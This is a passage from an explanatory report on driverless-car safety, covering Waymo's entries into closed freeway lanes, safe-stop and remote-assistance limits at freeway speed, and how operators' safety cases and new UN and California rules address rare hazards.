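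The autumn failures may also have come mainly from the software not recognizing closed lanes. Wilkins quotes a description of the second defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and the description doesn't mention other hazards taking priority. That wording fits a remedy that corrected how the software ranked hazards but left it unable to detect some closures, as in the last row of the table. The evidence is thin, because a short recall description may leave out a cause.

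A later software release could have undone part of the fix. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as warning that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes miles driven in the past a poor guide to the current system. For the same reason, a fix that worked in one release may not work in a later one. Waymo could check this by running the recordings from April and May through the software its cars used in October. If that software failed on them, the fix had been lost, and if it passed, the autumn closures were a new kind of problem.

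The fix may also have partly worked, with growth in driving hiding the improvement. Waymo reported 13 entries into closures in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, about 20% fewer per day. The whole fleet was driving about 50% more miles by late November than in June. If freeway driving grew by the same proportion, entries per freeway mile fell by almost half. The comparison is very rough because the entries came in clusters, Waymo restricted freeway driving during part of the spring, and both periods begin and end on days when a car entered a closure.

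Waymo had little time to test the June software on public roads, because its cars first returned to freeways nine days after the first installations. It could have run thousands of simulated closures in that time, and it may have tested the software before installing it. But if most of those simulations resembled the spring closures, they would have been a poor test of how the software handled different ones. After the update of 6 November, Waymo had even less time to check that the fix worked before the next failure.

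### A closure that killed three people in China

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car crashed on an expressway in Anhui province where repair work had closed the carriageway and diverted traffic onto the opposite side. The crash killed three university students. The car was driving under supervised assistance.

Xiaomi published a timeline from the car's data. The system was driving at 116 km/h (72 mph) when it detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later. Two to four seconds after the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier. The last speed Xiaomi could confirm before the impact was about 97 km/h (60 mph).

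At those speeds, the warning came roughly 60 to 120 metres before the barrier. An attentive driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond and then braked hard would have needed about 122 metres to stop, so the person supervising the car probably could not have avoided hitting the barrier by braking alone, even if they were a good driver.

The comparison with Waymo has limits. The SU7 was the standard model, without lidar, and its software was never meant to drive unsupervised. Waymo's cars also failed differently, by driving into lanes that were passable at the point of entry. Still, the crash shows what can happen when a car recognises a closure too late and something is in the way. Depending on the site, that could be a concrete barrier, a parked truck or a worker, so it must be partly luck that Waymo's entries caused no harm.

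### Isolated incidents or an imminent hazard

Waymo's spokesperson defended the company by saying that the encounters on US 101 involved no injuries or collisions, and Potter reports that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Rivers reports that the 11 events listed in the second recall also involved no collisions or injuries. The DMV, however, found an "imminent hazard to public safety", citing the cars' repeated entry into places where workers, vehicles and equipment were present.

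Eleven entries without a collision are weak evidence that entering a work zone is safe. If one entry in ten led to a collision, there would still be a 31% chance of no collisions in 11 independent entries. The evidence is even weaker if the entries were not independent. Crash statistics don't include these events, because none of the cars hit anything.

Whether the incidents were isolated depends on how many closures the cars handled correctly. Suppose the fleet passed 10,000 work zones a day, many of them small sites on city streets, and only one in 100 was a closed freeway lane. Eleven entries in 40 days would then be about one for every 36,000 work zones, but about one for every 360 freeway closures. To support its claim, Waymo would need to publish how many active freeway closures its cars encountered and how many they entered.

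Human drivers also drive into work zones, sometimes drunk or asleep, and kill people there. Neither Waymo's statements nor the DMV's include a comparable rate for human drivers. The DMV's finding therefore doesn't establish that Waymo's cars were more dangerous than human drivers around freeway work zones, let alone on roads in general, where Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have.

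The DMV has the better argument on the narrower question of whether the cars should have stayed on freeways in November. The failures had already recurred after a recall, they could involve several cars at once, and the people most at risk were workers on foot, who had not chosen to ride in a driverless car. Waiting for a collision would have exposed those workers to danger in order to learn how often a car entering a construction zone causes harm.

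The restriction stays until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* reports that the company must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. Because Waymo's approved domain is so wide, this demand covers much more than how the cars handle closed lanes. The DMV's public statement doesn't specify a test, a mileage or an acceptable failure rate, and the department has given no timeline for its decision.

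## Stopping safely at freeway speed and asking a person for help

An ADS that can't resolve a situation can fall back on a minimal risk condition, usually a stop, or on remote assistance. These work well together on a city street, where a car can stop, ask for help and wait for an answer. On a freeway, stopping can itself cause a crash, and if the car keeps moving, the answer often comes too late to use.

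### Exit, shoulder or lane

The table ranks the places where a robotaxi in trouble at 65 mph can stop, from best to worst.

| Where the car stops | Time needed | What must still work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the next exit, a mile ahead | 55 seconds at 65 mph, 80 at 45 mph | Sensors, computers, steering and brakes | The fault gets worse on the way |
| On the shoulder | About 15 seconds from the right lane | Steering, brakes and a view of the shoulder | Traffic passing close by |
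| In its lane | 4 to 10 seconds | Brakes, and enough steering to stay in the lane | Traffic coming from behind |

The order can change with the fault. If smoke is filling the cabin, the passengers need to get out quickly, so the shoulder is better than an exit a mile away. A car that has lost its forward sensors shouldn't drive another mile either. Some bridges and many work zones have no shoulder. Waymo tells riders that its cars will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road when that is the safest option. It asks riders to stay inside with their seat belts fastened.

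Stopping in a lane is worse on a freeway than on a slower street, partly because other cars would hit the stopped car harder. If a car hits a stopped car of the same weight without braking, and the two move off together, the people in the stopped car are thrown into motion at half the other car's speed. That is about 32 mph on a 65 mph freeway and about 12 mph on a 25 mph street.

The danger also grows the longer the car is stopped, so getting it moving again quickly matters a great deal. As an invented example, suppose 1,500 vehicles an hour come up behind the stopped car, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of crashing as it passes. The chance of a crash is then about 0.5% after two minutes and 11% after 45 minutes.

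### What backup systems have to do

At freeway speed, a car needs working steering even to stop in its lane. A car pointing one degree away from the direction of its lane drifts about a metre sideways while braking hard from 65 mph, more than the 0.85 metres it has to spare on each side. It drifts only 16 centimetres when braking from 25 mph.

Backup brakes need to be nearly as strong as the main ones. If they are half as strong, the robotaxi's stopping distance from 65 mph grows from 75 metres to about 135. A backup computer has to be running already when the main one fails, because a car at that speed covers about 870 metres in the 30 seconds a restart might take. The backups also need their own power supply, since one electrical fault could otherwise disable the steering, brakes and computers together.

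Losing the motor is less serious. On level ground, an electric car can coast for more than a kilometre before it slows from 65 to 25 mph, far enough to reach a shoulder and often an exit.

Waymo (2020) listed a fallback to a minimal risk condition as part of its self-driving system. The company has its vehicle suppliers build in redundant braking and steering, and the self-driving system has redundant computers and sensors. These backups protect against broken parts, but they don't help when every part works and the car reaches a limit its operator set, as seems to have happened on US 101 in October 2025.

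### The crash on US 101

On a rainy Saturday morning that month, a routing error sent a driverless Waymo car with a passenger aboard onto US 101 just south of the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Waymo was testing freeway driving at the time but had not qualified this car for it.

NHTSA's *Report 30270-11997* contains Waymo's account of what followed. The car stopped at a stop sign where the on-ramp met the highway, drove about 30 metres along the right-hand lane, and stopped again at a spot with no shoulder. Two buses and two passenger vehicles came off the ramp and passed it on the left. After the car had been there for 2 minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV came past the same stop sign and moved into the lane to the Waymo's left. The SUV's front corner hit the side of a pickup truck already in that lane. The pickup lost control,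 broke through the barrier on the right and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below.

Two people in the pickup told police they had back pain but declined to go to hospital. The Waymo touched neither vehicle, which complicates counting the event in crash statistics.

The car had stopped in an especially dangerous place, because drivers who join a freeway from a stop sign need the right-hand lane to pick up speed. A vehicle accelerating briskly from a stop, at 3 metres per second squared, reaches only about 30 mph in 30 metres. Anyone steering around the Waymo therefore had to enter the next lane slowly, in the rain, among vehicles that were probably going much faster. The SUV's driver still had a duty to check that the lane was clear, and four other drivers had managed it.

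After the crash the passenger got out, and the car drove on along US 101 by itself, so it was physically able to drive there. Waymo doesn't explain in its report what allowed the car to restart. Driving at a moderate speed to the next exit would probably have been less dangerous than staying stopped at the end of an on-ramp, although Waymo could argue that it had not yet shown this car to be safe at freeway speed.

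The report form records the car as being within its ODD, presumably because Waymo's approved domain includes freeways. If so, the car crossed a limit that Waymo had set itself, and an outsider couldn't tell from the form that the car was somewhere it shouldn't have been.

### Stopping at the edge of the map

Something similar had happened in April 2024, when seven Waymo cars returning to their depot in San Francisco came to a road closure. The only way around it was by freeway, where Waymo wasn't allowed to drive without a human at the wheel. The cars pulled away from the closure and stopped, blocking other drivers, and Waymo took up to 30 minutes to clear them, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

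In early March 2026 a Waymo car stopped on a highway on-ramp in Miami, where the company didn't begin introducing highway travel until April. Most of the details come from the rider's Reddit post, as retold in Miami New Times' *Self-Driving Waymo Traps Rider on Miami's MacArthur Causeway*. Construction had closed Biscayne Boulevard, so the car headed for the MacArthur Causeway. At the edge of its permitted area it braked hard and stopped diagonally across the ramp. When the rider demanded that it move, it went a little further up the ramp and braked again.

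The rider sat there for 45 minutes while other cars swerved to avoid them. Waymo's support staff wanted the highway patrol to drive the car away, but state road workers said officers wouldn't come and that they themselves couldn't legally drive it. A Waymo technician arrived but refused to approach the car. A tow truck eventually removed it. Waymo didn't dispute the account in its statement, and conceded that the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence".

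Nothing was blocking the road ahead of the cars in Miami or on US 101. A boundary on where a car may drive is useful for planning routes, but it is a poor reason to brake. Before the car passes the last turn-off, the software should check what lies beyond it. If the car crosses the boundary anyway, it should be allowed to continue to the next exit.

*Understanding AI* reviewed 78 crashes that involved driverless Waymo cars and caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. Most seemed to be other drivers' fault. In the crashes where Waymo's car may have contributed, its usual mistake was stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

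### A hundred cars at once in Wuhan

The most serious shutdown so far happened in China, where Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, is the largest operator, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Starting at 20:57 on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars across Wuhan stopped on main roads and elevated expressways. Witnesses told TechNode (2026) that some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, Reuters (2026) reported, and some passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

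Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, although several crashes seem to have resulted. A few weeks later, the Chinese government suspended new autonomous driving permits nationwide, according to Fortune (2026).

Police didn't say which system failed. Stopping in lane was either the planned fallback or the result of that fallback failing. Each car's backup brakes and computers are designed for faults that affect one car at a time, but a fault in something the whole fleet shares can defeat the backups on every car at once. Recovery also takes longer when many cars stop together. Twenty crews that each needed 25 minutes per car would take more than two hours to clear 100 cars.

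A car stopped in a fast lane may still meet the usual definition of a minimal risk condition, because it is stable and has stopped. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for years that the SAE standard should set a minimum requirement for what counts. In his view, a car that simply pauses in a live lane, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3 instead of level 4. A minimum requirement would be most valuable on freeways, where the difference between a good stop and a bad one is greatest. It would have to allow for emergencies, since a car whose steering has failed may have nowhere better to stop.

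### What remote helpers are allowed to do

Operators describe remote assistance as advice. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use it. Aurora's head of government relations, Interiano (2026), replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that its staff can suggest what a truck should do, for example at an unusual road closure, but can't steer or brake it. The truck follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. If nobody answers its request for help, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

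Waymo's reply to the senator describes a similar arrangement. Its helpers don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, keeps driving itself in the meantime, and can reject the answer. Waymo wrote that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, that the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives, and that it didn't design the requests to help avoid collisions. If the connection fails, the car can continue until it finds a place to pull over. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

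Tesla gives its staff more control. As a last resort, they can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph, but they can take over only when it is stopped or barely moving.

Waymo has one tool specifically for fast roads. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder, a specially trained employee can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, with the wheels at a fixed angle, until it is out of the lane. At an angle of 15 degrees, this would take about 11 metres and 12 seconds. By February 2026 Waymo had never used the tool outside training. It couldn't have cleared the lane on US 101 in October 2025, because there was no shoulder for the car to move onto.

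### Four conditions, and ten seconds at 65 mph

Koopman argues that robotaxis can't currently work without advice from human helpers, except in very restricted conditions. He says relying on this advice is safe only if the car detects when it needs help, the helper understands the scene and has enough time and authority to resolve it, and helpers seldom make mistakes that the car can't catch.

The first condition may be the hardest to meet, because machine-learning software tends to be overconfident in situations it hasn't learned. A car that mistakes a coned-off lane for an open one won't ask for help, so having more helpers or faster connections makes no difference.

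Koopman says a helper can take tens of seconds to understand the scene. The live video may not be enough, because the car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back. At 65 mph, that was 14 seconds ago, so the helper also has to look at earlier footage.

The main difficulty with asking a person for help on a freeway is lack of time. At 65 mph, a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds. If it detects an obstacle 250 metres ahead and asks for help immediately, it reaches the obstacle in 8.6 seconds, before a ten-second answer arrives. Slowing steadily would give it a little more time, but a car that stops on the freeway to wait for an answer still risks a collision.

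The network causes very little of this ten-second delay, and nearly all the rest is human thought. Waymo gives its median one-way delay as about 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A round trip therefore takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, in which the car travels 9 or 15 metres.

Remote assistance can therefore settle what a stopped car does next, but it can't prevent a collision that is seconds away. It can also help a moving car if the warning comes early. When one car reports a closure, helpers have nearly a minute to advise a car a mile behind it.

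The car usually responds first and a person helps afterward, as happened in a surface-street collision in January 2026, when a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the car braked by itself, and a helper in Michigan called 911 after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb.

Helpers also need the authority to act on what they understand. In Miami, Waymo's support line staff knew the car was blocking a ramp, but 45 minutes passed before anyone moved it.

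The fourth condition is difficult because the car requests help with exactly the things it can't assess itself. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a helper gave it wrong information. The report uses the case to question the companies' assurances. Waymo says its cars can refuse unsafe suggestions. This probably works when the danger is a cyclist the sensors can detect, but it works less well when the question is whether a lane is legally open.

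Even a low error rate can produce many wrong answers across a large fleet. If a fleet driving 4 million miles a week sent helpers one question every 100 miles, and they got one answer in 1,000 wrong, they would give 40 wrong answers a week. Most would presumably be harmless. Both rates are invented because the companies don't publish the real ones.

### What the audit checked

Waymo points to an independent audit as evidence that its remote assistance is sound. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, reviewed how staff are trained and how they work, and spent several days at one of the sites. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors confirmed that its remote assistance policies and practices follow industry best practice. They also checked whether the work counted as giving advice or as remote driving.

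The audit is useful evidence that the programme exists as Waymo describes it and that its staff receive proper training. However, the benchmark comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, and Aurora says it led the effort to write the definitions. Waymo's summary of the audit includes no error rate, response times or test of what happens when requests outnumber helpers.

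The Markey report criticises Waymo for the longer communication delay to its helpers in the Philippines, who make up about half of the total. An extra tenth of a second each way matters little when a helper takes several seconds to answer a question, though it would matter a great deal if the helper were steering the car remotely. The report's concern that these helpers don't need an American driving licence is more reasonable, though Waymo says it trains them on local road rules and reserves complex emergencies for staff in the United States.

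The strongest objection is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo replied that the raw number of requests is not very informative because its cars resolve most of them without help. Waymo could address this by publishing how many requests a helper answered, how long each answer took and how often the car changed its plan as a result.

No federal standard governs remote assistance. Sierra Daily News reported that California's April 2026 rules included new standards for remote staff. Draft text from the California DMV applied training and qualification requirements to remote assistants for commercial fleets.

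### When many cars ask at the same time

On 20 December 2025, a month after Waymo announced the audit, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some of them request confirmation from a human helper and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California regulators in a filing that these requests rose far above their normal level from about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, some cars waited at junctions, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

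Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. That total overstates the effect of the slow answers, because it includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, and more than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes address power cuts, but an earthquake or a wildfire might produce many requests of a different kind.

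A comparable surge on a freeway would be more dangerous. Suppose 800 cars ask for help at once, and 100 of them are stopped in freeway lanes. If all 70 helpers are free and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can help 140 cars a minute, and the last car waits nearly six minutes. Using the earlier invented figures of 1,500 vehicles an hour and a one-in-10,000 chance that each one crashes, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 100 freeway cars causes a crash.

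The order in which helpers answer makes a large difference. If they answered the freeway cars first, the last of them would wait about 43 seconds, and the chance of a crash would fall to about 9%. Smith suspects that companies across the industry sort and assign requests poorly, and that this can cause longer delays than a shortage of helpers alone would. He also noticed that some stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so helpers may have to free particular cars before the rest can move.

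## How operators argue that rare events are covered: the safety case

Safe stops and remote helpers limit the harm when an ADS meets something it can't handle. Before an operator removes the driver, it also has to argue that such events will be rare enough, or mild enough, for the fleet to be acceptably safe. It makes that argument in a safety case. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which explains Waymo's method, takes its definition of the term from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. Other industries adopted safety cases earlier, often after a disaster. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

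A safety case starts with one broad claim, for instance that a fleet running a particular software release is acceptably safe on the freeways of Phoenix. The operator divides this claim into subclaims, and divides those again, until each is narrow enough for a test result, an inspection or a driving log to support it. The operator also states the argument's assumptions, such as those about the weather or the size of the fleet.

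A safety case can fail even when all its evidence is sound, because its subclaims may not be enough to establish the claim they support. For example, an operator might show that its cars avoid mattresses, wrong-way drivers and people on foot, but the cars could still mishandle a police traffic break that nobody thought to include.

### A branch for closed freeway lanes

No operator appears to have published its argument about closed freeway lanes. As an illustration, one branch of a safety case might begin with the claim that a driverless car enters a closed lane at most once for every 10,000 closures it passes, not counting entries that a worker or police officer directs. The operator would assume that the sensors are working, that the car runs the software release the engineers tested, and that road crews lay out closures much as they did in recent months.

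| Subclaim | Evidence that would support it | Event that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers know the kinds of closure the car will meet | A log of closures on these freeways in which new kinds have become very rare | A closure that fits no category in the log, such as one marked only by patrol cars |
| The car recognises a closure in time to stay out | Detection rates at different distances, on recordings that engineers kept out of training | A car drives between cones while its software rates the lane as open |
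| The planner keeps the car out even in difficult traffic | Simulated closures with a truck close behind and braking cars ahead | A car identifies the closure and enters anyway |
| A car that does enter slows down, leaves safely and warns the fleet | Track tests, and drills that time how fast staff reroute other cars | A car speeds up inside the work zone, or another follows it in after the warning should have gone out |
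| Each new release is at least as good as the last | Every recorded closure, replayed through the release before launch | A release fails at a closure that an earlier one handled |

The subclaims about recognition and planning match the two causes Waymo gave in its June recall report. With a branch like this, engineers can trace an entry to the subclaim it disproves, instead of recording only that something went wrong in a work zone.

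If an operator claims that its cars never enter closed lanes, one entry disproves the claim. A claim about a rate is harder to refute, so the operator needs to decide beforehand how many entries would refute it. A fleet that exactly meets the target of one entry per 10,000 closures has a 39% chance of at least one entry in 5,000 closures, but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. Three entries at separate closures would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, but three cars entering the same closure would count for less.

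The assumptions can also fail while all the test results stay correct. For example, if crews in a new city space their cones differently, the operator's evidence is still good, but the claim it supports no longer applies.

### What Waymo checks before approving a release

The top claim in Waymo's safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. Favarò and colleagues define unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts, a definition they take from ISO 26262, the international standard on failures in car electronics. The definition sets no numerical limit, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

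Waymo sorts hazards into three layers. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) these were hardware, behaviour and operations, and the company has since renamed the first "architectural" and the third "in-service operational". A blind spot between sensors is an architectural hazard, driving too close to a cyclist is a behavioural one, and letting an intruder into the car is an operational one. Engineers can often defend against one hazard in several layers. For closed lanes, they could fit sensors with a longer range, make the planner less likely to cross a line of cones, and have staff block announced closures on the map.

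Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, published the 12 acceptance criteria that Waymo applies to each release.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could succeed, and how much harm could follow |
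| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed a measurable test, and the risk from any that hasn't |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well the car handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, strandings and slow driving, including near high-speed routes |
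| Rules of the road | Scores in traffic-law scenarios, and predicted rates of violation |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of foreseeable scenarios that could injure people badly, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Each software bug, rated by the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
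| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, with deadlines for resolving any above "very low" risk |
| Field safety | New risks that appear in service, with the option of suspending it |

Waymo's safety case has a branch for each criterion, so it is organized by testing method rather than by hazard. Closed lanes would presumably come up under several criteria, including rules of the road and high severity. Collision avoidance testing does not cover them, because it includes only conflicts that someone else starts, and a robotaxi that drives into a work zone starts the conflict itself. A perfect score on that criterion is therefore no evidence that a robotaxi will stay out of work zones.

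The high-severity criterion addresses the long tail most directly because it tracks how fast new dangerous scenarios appear. However, engineers applying it also rank those scenarios by frequency to choose what to improve, with a cutoff that the paper gives only as "X%". If the scenarios are grouped narrowly, thousands of rare groups could each fall below the cutoff but together account for much of the risk. Broad groups, such as one covering every way of entering a closed area, would largely avoid this problem.

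Approval passes through three levels at Waymo. The employee responsible for each method writes a report on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides. They weigh the criteria by judgement because Waymo has no way yet to combine risks from such different sources into one figure. None of the criteria automatically outranks the rest, though single events have blocked releases.

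The board can also approve a release with limits, such as a mileage cap or a staged introduction, which helps control hazards nobody has found. If a release has a hidden flaw that causes one crash every 5 million freeway miles, a cap of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number of crashes before the next review to 0.1. The cap works only if someone notices the flaw's less serious effects by then.

### Aurora's case for a freeway route

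Aurora's first driverless service was on freeways, so its safety case had to address high speed from the start. *Aurora begins commercial driverless trucking in Texas* (Awan, 2025) reports that the company began regular deliveries between Dallas and Houston around the beginning of May 2025, after it had "closed" the case, which roughly means that it considers the evidence for its claims complete. Aurora reports in *Guiding the Industry* that it has closed the safety case for several releases.

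Aurora's *Welcome to Safety Case 101* sets out five principles: the system should be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Hundreds of claims and subclaims fall under them. Proficiency covers normal driving and testing, while the fail-safe principle covers detecting faults and reaching a minimal risk condition. Resilience covers cybersecurity and foreseeable misuse, according to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025). The evidence in Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* also covers the company itself, including internal audits of whether staff follow their own procedures.

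Aurora plans a separate safety case for each combination of use, vehicle and operational design domain. A freight route between two cities is a much smaller domain than Waymo's, and engineers can drive all of it repeatedly to learn every ramp and bridge. That reduces the number of road layouts they have to cover, but a mattress on the road or a wrong-way driver can still turn up on any single route.

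Aurora and Waymo also build their cases in different directions. Aurora starts from principles and then looks for evidence, so a claim without evidence is a visible gap. Favarò and colleagues (2023) prefer to start from methods that Waymo's engineers already use, because claims written from the top down can fail to reflect what happens in the company. But if none of those methods covers a hazard, there may be no visible gap for a reviewer to find.

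### Hazards nobody has listed

ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A standard row of cones that the car has handled many times | Half-hidden cones that engineers know the software sometimes misses |
| Unknown | A sofa in the lane that nobody has tested, but that the car would avoid like any solid object | A police traffic break without cones, before anyone has thought of testing one |

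Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or narrowing the ODD. They search for unknown ones through driving and simulation, which Waymo calls "discovery". Because this search never ends, the operator also needs a criterion for how much risk may remain. *Risk Management Core* (2023) explains that such criteria define the level at which risk becomes unreasonable.

A new software release can make a known safe scenario hazardous, so any count of known and unknown hazards applies only to one software version in one ODD.

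UL 4600 puts more weight on the argument and on what happens after launch. It lists topics that a safety case must consider but lets the operator choose how to build the case. Under the standard, the operator should also attach measurable indicators to claims and revise the case when road results contradict them. This approach means that operators should expect unlisted hazards and update the safety case when one first appears, even if nobody gets hurt.

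Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, argues that every edge case needs an immediate operational response and a later engineering fix. He points out that aviation would never have become so safe if engineers had waited for crashes before fixing problems. He thinks the test is whether people would accept the risk from the edge cases that remain, and that robotaxis are easily a decade from passing it, if they ever do.

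An operator can learn from an event on the road only if somebody notices it. A robotaxi that mistakes a closed lane for an open one, drives through it and hits nothing may log the trip as uneventful. The operator could catch this by comparing its cars' tracks with highway agencies' closure records the next day. That check would miss emergency closures that the agencies never recorded, so riders' complaints and calls from road crews matter too.

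### Safer on average, or safe in each situation

An operator that calls its fleet "acceptably safe" may mean that the fleet causes less harm than human drivers on average, or that it poses no unreasonable risk in any particular situation. A fleet can easily meet the first standard but fail the second.

Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers on a freeway network kill 50 road users and 2 workers in closed lanes each year. A driverless fleet takes over all the driving and kills 10 road users and 6 workers. Total deaths fall by 69%, but workers are three times as likely to be killed. Waymo was in a somewhat similar position in November 2026, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall but repeated failures in work zones.

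The case for judging by the average is strong if the only alternative is to ban the fleet. In the example, a ban would save 4 workers, but 40 other people would die. An operator usually has other options, such as routing cars away from active closures, which could protect the workers and keep most of the benefit. A risk that the operator could easily remove is much harder to call reasonable, especially when it falls on people who gain little from the service.

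The situational standard has a problem of its own, because anyone can divide driving into situations as finely as they like. Suppose a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers in each of 200 situations. A statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate would still flag the fleet as less safe in about 10 of them. Regulators would need to choose the situations beforehand, starting with those in which mistakes are most severe or the people at risk have no say.

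Favarò and colleagues (2025) call this a false choice and argue that an operator should use both kinds of measure. Earlier regulations were less clear. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that a UN regulation and the European Union's 2022 rules both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but use human driving as the baseline. This leaves it unclear how a manufacturer should deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

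### Who checks the argument

The most obvious objection to a safety case is that the company seeking approval also judges the argument. At Waymo, the team that writes the case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another employee reviews it for bias. All of them still work for a company that earns money when its cars drive. Evidence from 2026 on how well this arrangement works is mixed. Waymo's internal committee restricted freeway driving in April and May before any regulator ordered it to, but the company then sent its cars back with a fix that failed.

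Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because operators don't publish it. The 2025 paper contains no numerical targets and argues that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a fleet is ready. Aurora has published only the top four levels of its framework, though it released a 75-page safety report before its launch, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora unveils safety blueprint ahead of driverless truck debut*.

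Operators have fair reasons to keep parts of a safety case private, since it may contain trade secrets or describe weaknesses an attacker could use. Those reasons don't apply to a target for how often a car may enter a closed lane. Without a published target, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the 11 entries that autumn disproved a claim in its safety case or fell within what the Safety Board had accepted.

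A third objection comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a 2020 white paper that Favarò and colleagues discuss, she warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. After one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing 14 people, an official review found that those preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

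Waymo responds by adding two columns to the table that sets out each argument, one for limitations and one for counterarguments. These probably help, but the counterargument column is only for alternatives that Waymo has considered and rejected. Objections that still stand have to go under limitations. A stronger safeguard would be to name, before launch, the events that would refute each claim, particularly if the people looking for those events didn't answer to the team that wants the release approved. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that a well-made argument doesn't imply a good automated driving system.

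### What UN and California rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, the procedures a company uses to find and control risks. UN News (2026) reports that auditors must check this system and that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, said the drafts relied more on these duties and on in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

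The draft that a UN working party approved in January combined both standards of acceptability. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on Automated Driving Systems* says an automated driving system must be free of unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a "competent and careful" human. Matching a competent and careful human is a stricter test than beating the average driver. If drunk, distracted and speeding drivers covered a tenth of all miles but caused half of all crashes, the remaining drivers would crash at 56% of the average rate. A fleet with 30% fewer crashes than average would still crash about a quarter more often than those remaining drivers.

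The phrase is open to wide interpretation. In May, Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Manufacturers could compare the ADS with a model driver or set standards for particular behaviours. A behavioural standard seems better suited to closed lanes, where the main issue is whether the car should be there.

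The UN package contains a regulation for approving vehicles and a separate global technical regulation. The technical regulation takes effect only when a country writes it into its own law, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The US supported the draft and planned to publish it for public comment, but the UN vote by itself doesn't bind Waymo or Aurora in the United States.

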